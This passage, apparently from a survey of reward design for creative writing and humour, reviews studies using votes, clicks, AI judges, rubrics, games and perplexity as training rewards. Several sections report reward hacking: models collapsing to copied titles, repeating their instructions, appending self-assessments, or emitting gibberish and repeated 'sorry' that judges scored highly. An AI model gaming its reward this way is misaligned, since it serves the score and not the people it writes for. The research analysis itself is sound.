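The Reddit model has the highest accuracy on its own data but is almost useless on the other two sets. If a developer had tested it only on Reddit votes, its 83% accuracy would have made it look like an excellent humour reward. Training another model on that reward could have made its jokes more like successful Reddit posts without making them any funnier to the people who judged the other two sets.

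The model trained on Scale AI's assessors transfers much better. It is more accurate on Reddit than on its own data, perhaps because the assessors' choices were less consistent and therefore harder for any model to predict. These audiences seem to share some of their sense of what makes a joke work, since a clear punchline and a subverted expectation helped to predict the winner in all three sets.

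Differences in taste may not fully explain the failures. Humor Arena contains only machine-written one-liners, whereas people wrote the jokes on Reddit, so moving between the sets changes the jokes as well as the raters. LitBench's reward model also did badly when it moved from human stories to machine-written text. Reddit votes are also distorted in their own ways, and a model may have learned some of those distortions. Showing the same jokes to all three groups would separate these causes.

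For now, a general humour reward looks possible but much less accurate than the best single-audience figures suggest. Cross-audience scores in the table range from 51% to 72%, and even a single audience can contain groups with different tastes. A reward for a known audience is more realistic, provided the developer can get that audience to vote on the kind of jokes the model writes.

### Clicks, likes and reposts

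Social-media companies have enormous numbers of such votes, if a click or a like counts as one. In the largest test of the idea, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people would click (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

Advertisers often test several texts for one advertisement while keeping the image, title and target audience the same, so a difference in clicks mostly reflects the words. The team paired texts from these tests, trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs, and used PPO to train a language model to write texts that scored higher. They added a length penalty because the language model otherwise tended to write too much.

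In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that only imitated good advertisements. Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.03). They also created 18.5% more variations of their advertisements, which suggests that they liked the model's suggestions. Few trials of a trained writing model are this large, and the result supports the claim that a noisy human response can serve as a reward. But the trial measured clicks, which are nearly the same thing the model was rewarded for. Jiang and colleagues say that even for advertisers a click is only a stand-in for a purchase, and it is a still weaker stand-in for enjoying a joke.

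Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, tried something similar with far fewer resources. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to write posts about news articles for Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They scored existing posts by their reactions:

engagement = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

A post with one repost, two replies and ten likes scores 27. The adjusted score is this number minus the author's average over about five recent posts, so that popular accounts don't score higher merely because they have more followers. If the author usually gets 20, the post's adjusted score is +7.

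Nobody has reacted yet to a post the model has just written, so its reward is based on older posts. A program measures how close the new post is in meaning to each old post, multiplies that by the old post's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the highest result. For example, if a new post has a similarity of 0.8 to a post with a success score of 0.9, and 0.95 to a post with a score of 0.3, the products are 0.72 and 0.285, and the reward is 0.72. This method rewards resemblance to something that was once popular. It would be a poor measure for jokes, because a retelling that ruins the punchline can stay very close in meaning to the original.

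The first training run lasted 347 steps. The posts varied for about 80 steps, then began to converge. After step 100, all eight attempts at a post were identical and consisted of little more than the article's title and a link. Their rewards were identical too, so the model could learn nothing more from them.

Krishnan and Evans added penalties for sameness and repetition, but these could total 0.85, while typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8. The model started to repeat its own instructions, which was safer than trying to write. They then cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and varied the prompts. They report that the posts improved, but they left a full evaluation for later.

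Later work tries to predict people's reactions. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) filters a set of 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform, then trains a language model to predict from a user's history whether that person will like, share, save or dislike a new item. These predictions serve as rewards. In principle, such a model could reward a joke for suiting a particular reader, so no single reward would have to work for everybody. But the model is given only each item's title, description and some tags, so it may learn what attracts people to an item more than whether they enjoy it. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) targets humour more directly, with an audience model that estimates how likely a conversation is to get a laugh.

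## Building rewards from AI judges and written rubrics

A reward model trained on votes may need new votes for each new audience or kind of writing. A general-purpose language model can judge a story without them, because a developer only has to describe what to look for. It can also give reasons, which people can read and dispute. But to train on its judgments, a developer has to turn them into scores that at least roughly track quality, and do so quickly enough for millions of attempts.

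### From an opinion to a number

The simplest method is to ask an AI judge for a score. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring short stories of about 1,000 words, written for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt asks for a detailed critique, with examples from the story, before a score, so that the score can draw on the faults listed in the critique. It also asks that differences of even one or two points be meaningful, but the judge may not score that precisely. If it gives nearly every story a 7, GRPO will magnify whatever small differences remain, as it did with the eight captions.

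Asking which of two stories is better avoids the need for a consistent scale, but it can take many more judgements.

| Responses in the group | Mark each one | Compare all with one reference | Compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 |
| 24 | 24 | 23 | 276 |

In a run the size of R1-Zero's, comparing every pair of responses within each group of 16 would take about 40 million judgements, while comparing each response with a single reference would take about 5 million. An AI judge may write several hundred words per judgement, so the extra comparisons would be expensive. But an AI judge, unlike a panel of human readers, can be copied so that many judgements run at once.

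### A judge that writes its own principles

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, uses the less demanding kind of comparison. Most of its data is Chinese. The judge receives a request, two responses and some general principles of good writing. It first writes more specific principles for that request, which for a wedding speech might include warmth and brevity. It then critiques both responses against the principles and scores each from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed.

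To train the judge, the team started with about 10,000 pairs of written responses with a known human choice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 of these pairs, each in both orders, and asked it for principles, critiques and scores. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. The team kept only the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the human choice in both orders, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the results.

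The team then trained the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge received +1 for scoring the human favourite higher and −1 for scoring it lower. If it chose correctly by less than two points, it received proportionately less, so a lead of half a point was worth 0.25. This pushed the judge to separate responses clearly. The team had to stop early because by the end the judge was getting more than 95% of the pairs either always right or always wrong, and it could learn nothing from such pairs.

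Jia and colleagues call the resulting rewards verifiable. As with the caption judges that Vural and colleagues trained, the rewards used to train the judge are verifiable, because a program can check each of its choices against a human's, but the rewards used to train the writing model are not.

To train the writing model, the team replaced GRPO's formula with a simpler rule, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes 16 responses to a request, and the software picks one at random as the reference. Each response that the judge scores above the reference gets +1, and the rest get −1. The rule uses these numbers directly as the advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

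A single random reference works on average. A response that is better than three-quarters of the group will beat a random reference about three times in four, so its expected reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. A middling response averages about zero. An unusually good or bad reference would give nearly every response the same reward, so the team drops a request if the 16 rewards add up to more than 60% of the group size in either direction. For example, the team drops a request with thirteen +1s and three −1s, which add up to 10 (62.5% of 16), but keeps one with twelve +1s and four −1s, which add up to 8 (50%).

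The reference also improves with the model, since it always comes from the latest batch. The team considered using the best response from an earlier round instead, but an improving model would soon have beaten it too easily.

The results depend heavily on which judge scores the responses. The company's own test has 211 requests, and its scores come from a separate reward model trained on human judgements of responses to those requests. WritingBench is the public test described earlier.

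| Model | Company's test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen3-32B | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base model trained with a score-only reward model and GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base model trained with the comparing judge (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Alibaba's released version of Qwen3-32B | 3.32 | 8.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.20 | 8.55 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| In-house model trained with a score-only reward model and GRPO | 3.69 | 8.77 |
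| In-house model trained with the comparing judge (Writing-R1) | 3.93 | 8.68 |

Writing-Zero beats DeepSeek-R1 and the released Qwen model on the company's test but loses to both on WritingBench. The highest WritingBench score, 8.87, went to a model whose responses had started to turn into gibberish during training, so these WritingBench scores are a poor guide to quality. The company's test looks more sensible, but the same team built both the model and the test, and chose the data for the test's scorer.

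People compared only the stronger model, Writing-R1, on 166 requests. They preferred it to the in-house model it started from in 47 cases, preferred the older model in 13 and rated the two equal in 106, which is a clear but modest gain. Against the version trained with the score-only reward model, it won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference small enough that chance could explain it.

The judge that gave the better training results was worse at predicting human choices. On creative writing, it picked the human favourite 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the score-only reward model. This may be because the score-only model's errors were more consistent, and consistent errors do more harm in training than random ones. The base model trained on the score-only rewards learned to append explanations of how well it had met the request. These made up 22% of its average response, compared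 with about 4% of Writing-Zero's. But the team changed the judge and the training rule together, so either could be responsible for the difference.

### Whether reasons help a judge

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), another group at Alibaba, built a more accurate judge, which chooses between two possible continuations of a story. It reads both continuations along with character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. Before choosing, it analyses qualities such as coherence, originality, emotional pull and how closely each version follows the outline.

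Professional screenwriters supplied more than 4,000 choices but no reasons, so the team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reasons. They kept about 1,400 examples in which Gemini made the same choice as the screenwriter regardless of which option came first, and fine-tuned the judge on them. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning on the remaining human choices, plus extra pairs on which several leading models all agreed. This stage gave extra weight to confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers, and halved the weight of confident correct ones.

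On 500 new pairs, the finished judge agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60% for Gemini, and 54.1% for a score-only reward model built on the same starting model. The judge, which gives reasons, therefore beat the score-only model by 14.2 percentage points, but two other comparisons found the opposite.

| Test | Score-only model | Judge trained to give reasons |
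|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, Reddit stories | 78% | 72% |
| Jia and colleagues, Chinese creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Li and colleagues, story continuations | 54.1% | 68.3% |

The studies' results may differ because they had different amounts of human data. Fein's score-only model learned from about 44,000 pairs. The Alibaba writing team's score-only model learned from about 200,000, while the judge it beat learned from about 10,000. The screenwriters provided only a few thousand. A score-only model has to learn what people like from these examples, whereas a judge that reasons in words can make more use of what it learned about stories in earlier training. That advantage would matter more when human choices are scarce. But the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

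Li and colleagues then used their judge to train a story model with 72 billion parameters, borrowing the random reference from *Writing-Zero*. On 300 new prompts, human readers preferred its stories 72.4% of the time and those of the same model before reinforcement learning 17.5% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% of comparisons with a version that differed only in being trained with the score-only reward model. This comparison isolates the judge's contribution better than *Writing-Zero* did, though the score-only reward model performed close to chance and so was easy to beat.

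The task suits an AI judge fairly well because it is much easier to tell whether a continuation follows an outline and keeps its characters consistent than whether it is moving. The story model also had extra training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. Beating Gemini on this task doesn't mean the system would write a better story from scratch.

### A rubric for one story

Judges like these determine what matters case by case, whereas a rubric sets the criteria in advance. Suppose the prompt asks for a story of under 600 words about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, with no flashbacks. A developer might write five weighted criteria and have an AI judge mark two stories out of 10 on each. The criteria and marks here are invented.

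| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| Something changes by the end | 25% | 7 | 8 |
| The keeper wants something particular | 20% | 7 | 8 |
| Exact language, no stock phrases | 20% | 6 | 9 |
| The ending surprises but fits | 15% | 7 | 8 |
| **Weighted total** | 100% | **7.4** | **7.4** |

Story A's total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.15 × 7 = 7.4. Researchers call training on such totals "rubrics as rewards". *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the judge reads the prompt, the response and the rubric and returns a number between 0 and 1, so both stories would earn 0.74.

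Story A follows the instructions but is a little flat, while Story B is livelier but has a flashback. Because their totals are tied, training would treat them as equally good, and the reward would not teach the model to keep B's language and drop its flashback. The weights matter as much as the marks. If the developer moved ten points of weight from instructions to language, A would fall to 7.0 and B would rise to 7.9. No calculation can establish which weights are right, so the reward partly reflects the developer's taste.

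Rubrics can describe very different tastes. One rubric in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) bases 15% of the total score on "Lexical Anarchy", a criterion that gives top marks for invented words and fractured syntax. Conventional, grammatically perfect prose gets 0 to 2. The same judge could therefore score a piece of experimental writing high or low depending on the rubric, provided it can tell inventive prose from incoherent prose.

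Writing a separate rubric for every prompt by hand would be slow, so some developers have a model write them. The critic in *UniCreative* (2026) identifies each request's genre and length, then writes five criteria for it. These focus on plot structure, character growth and pacing for a novel or script, and on concision, originality and emotional effect for a poem or slogan. The judge in *Writer-R1* (2026) gives each rubric item a whole-number score and a comment on strengths and possible improvements. Scoring each item separately leaves a record of why a story scored as it did, even if the model is then trained only on the total.

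### When a story breaks the rules

A client who has banned flashbacks might reject Story B however good its language is. Liao and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent wanted every broken instruction to count against a response. Their system gets a quality score from the writing reward model described earlier, then has a second language model list the request's explicit constraints. A response passes only if it meets all of them.

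Averaging quality and compliance scores doesn't guarantee that a response is penalised for breaking the rules. Suppose four responses have quality scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and only the last one passes the compliance check. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, the averages are 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.75. The first response is above the group mean of 0.375, so GRPO would make it more likely even though it broke the rules.

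Liao and colleagues instead calculate a penalty for each group that is just big enough to put every failing response below the new mean:

penalty = (n × highest failing score + n × gap − sum of all scores) ÷ (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is how many failed, and the gap is how far below the mean the best failing response must end up. In the paper's example, three responses have scores totalling 19, the only failing one has an 8, and the gap is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) ÷ 2 = 4, which cuts the 8 to 4. This lowers the total to 15 and the mean to 5, leaving the failing response one point below the mean. If the other two had scored 7 and 4, only the 7 would have a positive advantage. The formula is undefined when every response fails, because n − k is zero, and the system drops such groups.

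The team compared this rule with simpler rewards on a 32-billion-parameter model. Their own test, WriteEval, counts how often an AI judge prefers the model's response to a reference answer that human experts picked as the best of six leading models' attempts. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
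| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Plain average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| Penalty rule | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

Training on constraints alone made the writing worse, which fits the earlier point that checks on form don't reward quality. Training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, partly because its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens. The model trained with the penalty rule did best on all three measures, but its responses still lost to the experts' chosen answers nearly nine times in ten.

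Human evaluators also compared the models' overall performance on 200 requests. The penalty-trained model won 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5% with the plain-average model, and the rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract reports a 72.75% win rate in expert comparisons, which matches neither figure.

### One criterion at a time

A fixed rubric is also open to reward hacking. When Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve on a separate test. They also trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

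Their remedy assumes that a model can recognise good writing among its own stories more easily than it can produce it. To test this, they had models write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and pick a winner. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the winners to ordinary stories more than half the time. The advantage grew as the models had more stories to choose from, and it was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. If this assumption holds, training can make a model's best work more typical without any information from people or stronger models.

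A frozen copy of the original model serves as the judge. It compares every pair among eight stories on one criterion, and a story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training adds another criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion then carries half the weight, and the older ones split the other half equally.

With three criteria, the newest therefore gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. A story that beats six of the seven others on the newest criterion, three on the first and four on the second scores 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 = 0.68. The average win rate in a group is always 0.5. The method calculates a story's advantage as the plain difference from this average, as Liu and colleagues proposed, which gives this story +0.18.

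Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Because no human choices went into the training, this is among the better evidence that an AI judge can improve fiction in ways people notice. However, the original model was weak. It lost 88% of its comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training, and the trained model still lost 60%.

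The method combines two ideas, and the team tested them separately. The figures are win rates against the original model, with GPT-5.2 judging.

| | Judge gives marks | Judge compares pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| One criterion at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing pairs. Introducing the criteria gradually added only four points, and only when combined with comparisons. On a second test, the result also depended on the order of the criteria, with three other orders giving win rates from 51% to 72%. Scores and comparisons can give different results for the same stories. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons but gave them a lower average score (40.0) than the original model's (40.8).

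In health advice, by contrast, Motwani and colleagues found that marks improved scores by 13.4%, nearly as much as the 14.6% from comparisons. They point out that a judge using a health rubric can check whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, whereas a judge using a fiction rubric has to decide whether the plot has a clear structure. This supports a version of Wei's law for rubrics, in which a written criterion makes a good reward when someone could check it. For other criteria, the judge does better if it only has to pick the stronger of two stories.

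### Jokes that a judge picked

There is less evidence of this kind for comedy. The clearest attempt, *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), found that training on a judge's rankings gave no benefit beyond using them to choose examples. To get varied jokes, Ajayi and Mitra wrote six personas based on theories of humour, including a neurotic who turns anxiety into comedy, a cynic who attacks hypocrisy and a wordsmith who makes puns. Two language models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and a Qwen model, produced 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, four per persona. Meta's Llama 3.3 then compared each prompt's jokes in pairs, and these comparisons determined each joke's rating.

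The ratings were used in three ways to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The model was first fine-tuned to imitate the ten highest-rated jokes for each prompt, then trained further by two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred joke relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model. Here, each pair had one joke from the top five and one from the bottom five. An offline version of GRPO used the stored ratings to compute advantages.

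The ratings below come from 400 new prompts, with two different AI judges comparing the models' jokes.

| Model | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B without humour training | 643 | 703 |
| Plain fine-tuning on selected jokes | 1,128 | 1,132 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 1,124 | 1,138 |
| Fine-tuning, then offline GRPO | 1,071 | 1,080 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,260 | 1,228 |
| GPT-5 | 1,336 | 1,268 |

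Fine-tuning on selected jokes produced nearly all the improvement. DPO made no reliable difference, and offline GRPO made the model worse. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that good data matters more than the training method, and that preference training adds little once the examples are good enough.

That is a fair reading of the ratings for DPO, but they are much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the offline method isn't GRPO in the usual sense. The model imitated all 24 stored jokes, with more weight on the better ones, instead of writing new jokes and receiving rewards for them. A joke one standard deviation above the average counted about seven times as much as one equally far below it, but every weight was positive, so the model still learned a little from the worst jokes. Plain fine-tuning had left out the bottom 14. This difference may be enough to explain the drop, and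 a live version in which a judge scores new jokes could turn out differently.

The judge's preferences also shaped what the model learned. Llama chose the neurotic's jokes in 63% of the comparisons that included them and the wordsmith's in only 35%, so the selected training jokes included nearly three times as many by the neurotic as by the wordsmith. This preference would be useful if people shared it, but the human test leaves uncertain whether they do. Three evaluators compared 60 pairs of good jokes, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs. Random choices would have produced 25% agreement.

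The AI judge matched the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. The judge matched individual evaluators' votes only 52.4% of the time. The pairs were deliberately close, and the judge may be better at telling a good joke from a bad one. But a model's attempts at the same joke during training are often close too, and the judge would have to rank them.

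## Building rewards from games, prediction and human-written examples

The rewards described so far depend on someone's opinion of the work or reaction to it, such as a Reddit voter's, a screenwriter's or an AI judge's. Developers can sometimes instead reward something easier to measure that tends to go along with good writing. For example, they can reward a clue when it leads a partner to guess the right words, or a chapter plan when it makes the published chapter easier to predict.

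### A clue that a partner can decode

In the party game Codenames, one player knows which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue to them. Teammates, who see only the words, guess which ones the clue refers to. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) chose the game for *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* because it exercises two abilities that psychologists associate with creativity: divergent thinking, which produces many possible links between words, and convergent thinking, which picks the one that works.

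They point out that a chair, an altar and a stage are all platforms. Suppose those are the targets, and the board also has four words to avoid: train, ticket, suitcase and passport. The clue "platform" covers all three targets, but it might also make a guesser think of a railway station. The reward for a clue is

reward = (targets guessed ÷ all targets) − (wrong words guessed ÷ all wrong words) − (guesses not on the board ÷ all guesses)

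If the guesser picks stage, altar and train, the reward is 2/3 − 1/4 − 0 = 0.42. If the guesser finds all three targets, the reward is 1. A safer clue such as "furniture", meant only for the chair, would score at most 1/3. The reward is therefore higher for a clue that links more words, provided the guesser can still decode it. Understanding a joke similarly requires the listener to find the second reading that makes sense of the punchline. But the formula doesn't measure whether finding the link is enjoyable.

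In half of the training examples, the model gave clues and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed. In the other half, the model guessed from a stored clue. A program can score the guesses exactly, but a clue gets a low reward if Gemini guesses wrong, even if people would have understood it.

The training boards were also easier than the real game. On most of them, all the targets came from one topic and all the wrong words from another. If the targets were tide, wave and salt, "ocean" would probably earn full marks. Only the hardest quarter of the boards had some targets that shared a topic with the wrong words. So the models rarely needed a link as remote as the one between a chair and an altar.

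The team trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,680 examples. Training and testing cost about $3,000. The table gives one measure from each of the ten creativity tests and four reasoning tests, before and after training. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the ratings.

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Creativity** | | | |
| New uses for an object, creativity rating | 2.50 → 2.50 | 2.86 → 2.93 | 3.37 → 3.35 |
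| Lists of unrelated words, distinct words per 1,000 | 201 → 101 | 158 → 106 | 259 → 283 |
| One word that links three others | 5.5% → 5.9% | 11.4% → 12.6% | 34.3% → 35.1% |
| Interpreting metaphors | 35.4% → 36.5% | 44.2% → 45.9% | 46.5% → 47.9% |
| Matching New Yorker captions to cartoons | 40.6% → 43.3% | 53.6% → 53.9% | 57.1% → 59.6% |
| Practical problems with limited tools, feasibility rating | 2.86 → 2.97 | 2.72 → 2.75 | 2.93 → 2.94 |
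| Connections word puzzles fully solved | 11.5% → 11.7% | 29.9% → 27.6% | 50.8% → 47.2% |
| Five-sentence stories, creativity rating | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| 1,000-word stories, score out of 100 | 31.4 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 39.6 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
| Rating what words mean, average correlation with people | 0.465 → 0.466 | 0.533 → 0.526 | 0.535 → 0.549 |
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 43.3% → 56.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 80.0% → 66.7% |
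| AIME 2025 mathematics | 26.7% → 33.3% | 56.7% → 63.3% | 73.3% → 73.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 41.4% → 47.0% | 52.5% → 54.5% | 61.1% → 59.1% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 88.1% → 89.2% | 94.3% → 94.2% | 95.1% → 95.0% |

The largest model improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, which is more persuasive than the size of any single gain. Most gains were tiny, and the longer stories barely changed. Deshpande and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on a task without word association, so some of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general. The New Yorker test involves matching captions to cartoons, so the gain there is in understanding jokes and is little evidence of better joke writing.

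The results also show a trade-off between precision and diversity. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often makes a model more accurate but narrows the range of what it writes. After training, the smallest model improved on all four reasoning tests, but when asked for 100 lists of ten unrelated words, it used half as many distinct words as before. The largest model used a wider vocabulary after training but did worse on two of the reasoning tests.

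Deshpande and colleagues suggest that small models earn rewards by getting easy boards exactly right, while a large model can already do that and gains more from exploring. They present this as speculation, and three models are too few to establish it. The AIME 2024 test has only 30 problems, so the largest model's 13-point loss and the smallest model's 13-point gain are each a difference of four problems.

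The largest model also got worse at Connections, a puzzle that involves sorting 16 words into four groups, even though Connections is one of the tests most like Codenames. After training, the model reasoned for longer and more often broke the rule that each word belongs to one group (17 times, up from 7). With written reasoning turned off, it solved 27.3% of the puzzles both before and after training.

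### A plan that predicts the next chapter

Codenames rewards a single link between words, which is very different from managing a plot. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) used published novels to build a reward for planning a chapter. The reward depends on what the novel's author wrote next, so nobody had to rate the plans.

The planning model receives a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a more detailed plan. A frozen copy of the same model then measures how predictable the real next chapter is with and without the plan.

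The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

improvement = (1 − perplexity with plan ÷ perplexity without plan) × 100%

Suppose the text is "It was the gardener", each word is one token, and the model assigns the words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is 10. If a plan that identifies the gardener as the culprit raises the last probability to 0.16, the product becomes 0.0016 and the perplexity falls to 5, an improvement of 50%.

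One revelation has much less effect on a chapter of several thousand tokens, so the real improvements were small. The reward was 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. Before training, the plans made the real chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average. Training used 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books, and afterwards the plans improved prediction by an average of 0.6% for historical fiction and 1.7% for science fiction.

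For the human evaluation, an untrained copy of the model wrote chapters from these plans. For four books not in the training data, people who worked in creative writing compared these chapters with chapters produced in three other ways. The table shows the estimated chance that a reader would prefer the chapter from the trained planner.

| Quality | Against no plan | Against an untrained planner | Against a model that imitated chapters |
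|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% | 84.2% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% | 88.9% |
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% | 89.5% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% | 89.5% |
| Development | 52.9% | 66.7% | 89.5% |

The comparison with the untrained planner is the best test of the reward, because both versions wrote a plan first, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison used 20 pairs, with one judgement per pair. The 64.7% win rate would fit 11 wins, 6 losses and 3 ties, and random choices would do at least that well about one time in six. The win over the imitating model is clearer but less impressive, because that model had learned from few books and often repeated itself.

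Across 60 comparisons, the size of the improvement in prediction correlated with readers' preferences at 0.33, which makes it a usable but rough guide to quality. In early tests readers almost always preferred the real chapters, so Gurung and Lapata left those chapters out of the main comparison. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reuses the method, accurately calls the reward a proxy.

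The reward measures whether a plan fits the story so far and predicts what a professional author chose to do next. It can favour surprising choices, since a plan scores highest when it correctly predicts something the model would otherwise have rated unlikely. But a plan for a different and better chapter may get no reward. The reward also trains only the planning, not the prose, and the planner doesn't have to invent the main events because the synopsis supplies them.

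### Surprise that still fits the cartoon

Comedy seems well suited to a reward based on probability, because a punchline has to be unexpected. Surprise alone isn't enough, since shuffling the words of a sentence also makes it surprising. In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, used a score that sets surprise against relevance:

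score = 0.5 × log P(cartoon description | caption) − 0.5 × log P(caption | cartoon description)

The first term is higher when a model can more easily infer the cartoon from the caption. The second raises the score when the caption is hard to predict from the cartoon. Lange averaged the calculation over tokens so longer captions would not automatically seem more surprising.

One cartoon in the thesis shows two sharks talking, one with a mannequin in its teeth. A person captioned it "I had the tailor over for lunch". The log-probabilities below are invented to show how the score works for this caption and two worse ones.

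| Caption | Cartoon given caption | Caption given cartoon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That shark has a mannequin" | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.50 |
| "I had the tailor over for lunch" | −2.3 | −3.5 | +0.60 |
| "My bicycle is Belgian" | −4.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 |

The best caption scores highest here, but the irrelevant one scores above the literal one because it is so surprising. The relevance term also measures only whether a caption refers to the cartoon, so it can't detect the step that turns the tailor from a visitor into a meal.

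Lange combined this score with a humour judge, a reward model trained on New Yorker votes. The judge picked the funnier caption in 65% of test pairs. Lange first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate the top 10% of captions for each cartoon, then trained versions of it with GRPO, using the humour judge, the surprise-and-relevance score, the separate parts of that score, or a mixture as the reward.

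None of the versions became funnier. In one set of runs, more than 70% of the captions were identical to those the model wrote before reinforcement learning. Human captions were about as relevant as the model's but nearly twice as surprising, scoring 3.26 against 1.70 on the thesis's scale. Rewarding surprise alone raised the model's score only to 1.76.

When Lange raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the model changed a great deal and learned to exploit the reward. At the highest rates it gave all 44 validation cartoons the same caption. Its output included "sorry" repeated over and over, and "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle". The humour judge scored such text above the original captions. Adding nonsense examples to the judge's training didn't solve this, and it reduced the judge's accuracy on human captions from 81% to 62%.

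To check whether the training software was at fault, Lange rewarded any caption of at least five characters, and that reward rose as expected. Two other training methods, PPO and DPO, did no better than GRPO with the humour rewards. These tests support Lange's conclusion that the rewards were the problem, at least for this model and judge, but they don't rule out that a better judge would work.

In the human study, 46 people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. Human-written captions from the contest's top 10% came first 66.4% of the time. Captions from the model trained only by imitation came first 18.9% of the time, and those from the version trained on the mixed reward 14.7%. In direct comparisons, people preferred the imitation model's captions to the mixed-reward version's 51.8% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

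Lange also trained models to make news headlines funny by changing one word. The judge for this task was right on only 57% of pairs from new headlines. It overrated an edit that changed "Florida" to "tree", giving "The Puerto Rican migration could shape tree politics for years to come". People rated this 0.4 out of 3, while the judge rated it 2.94. It underrated a headline in which a butler brought Donald Trump a comb instead of a Coke, which makes sense as a joke about Trump's hair. People rated this 2.6, while the judge rated it 0.23.

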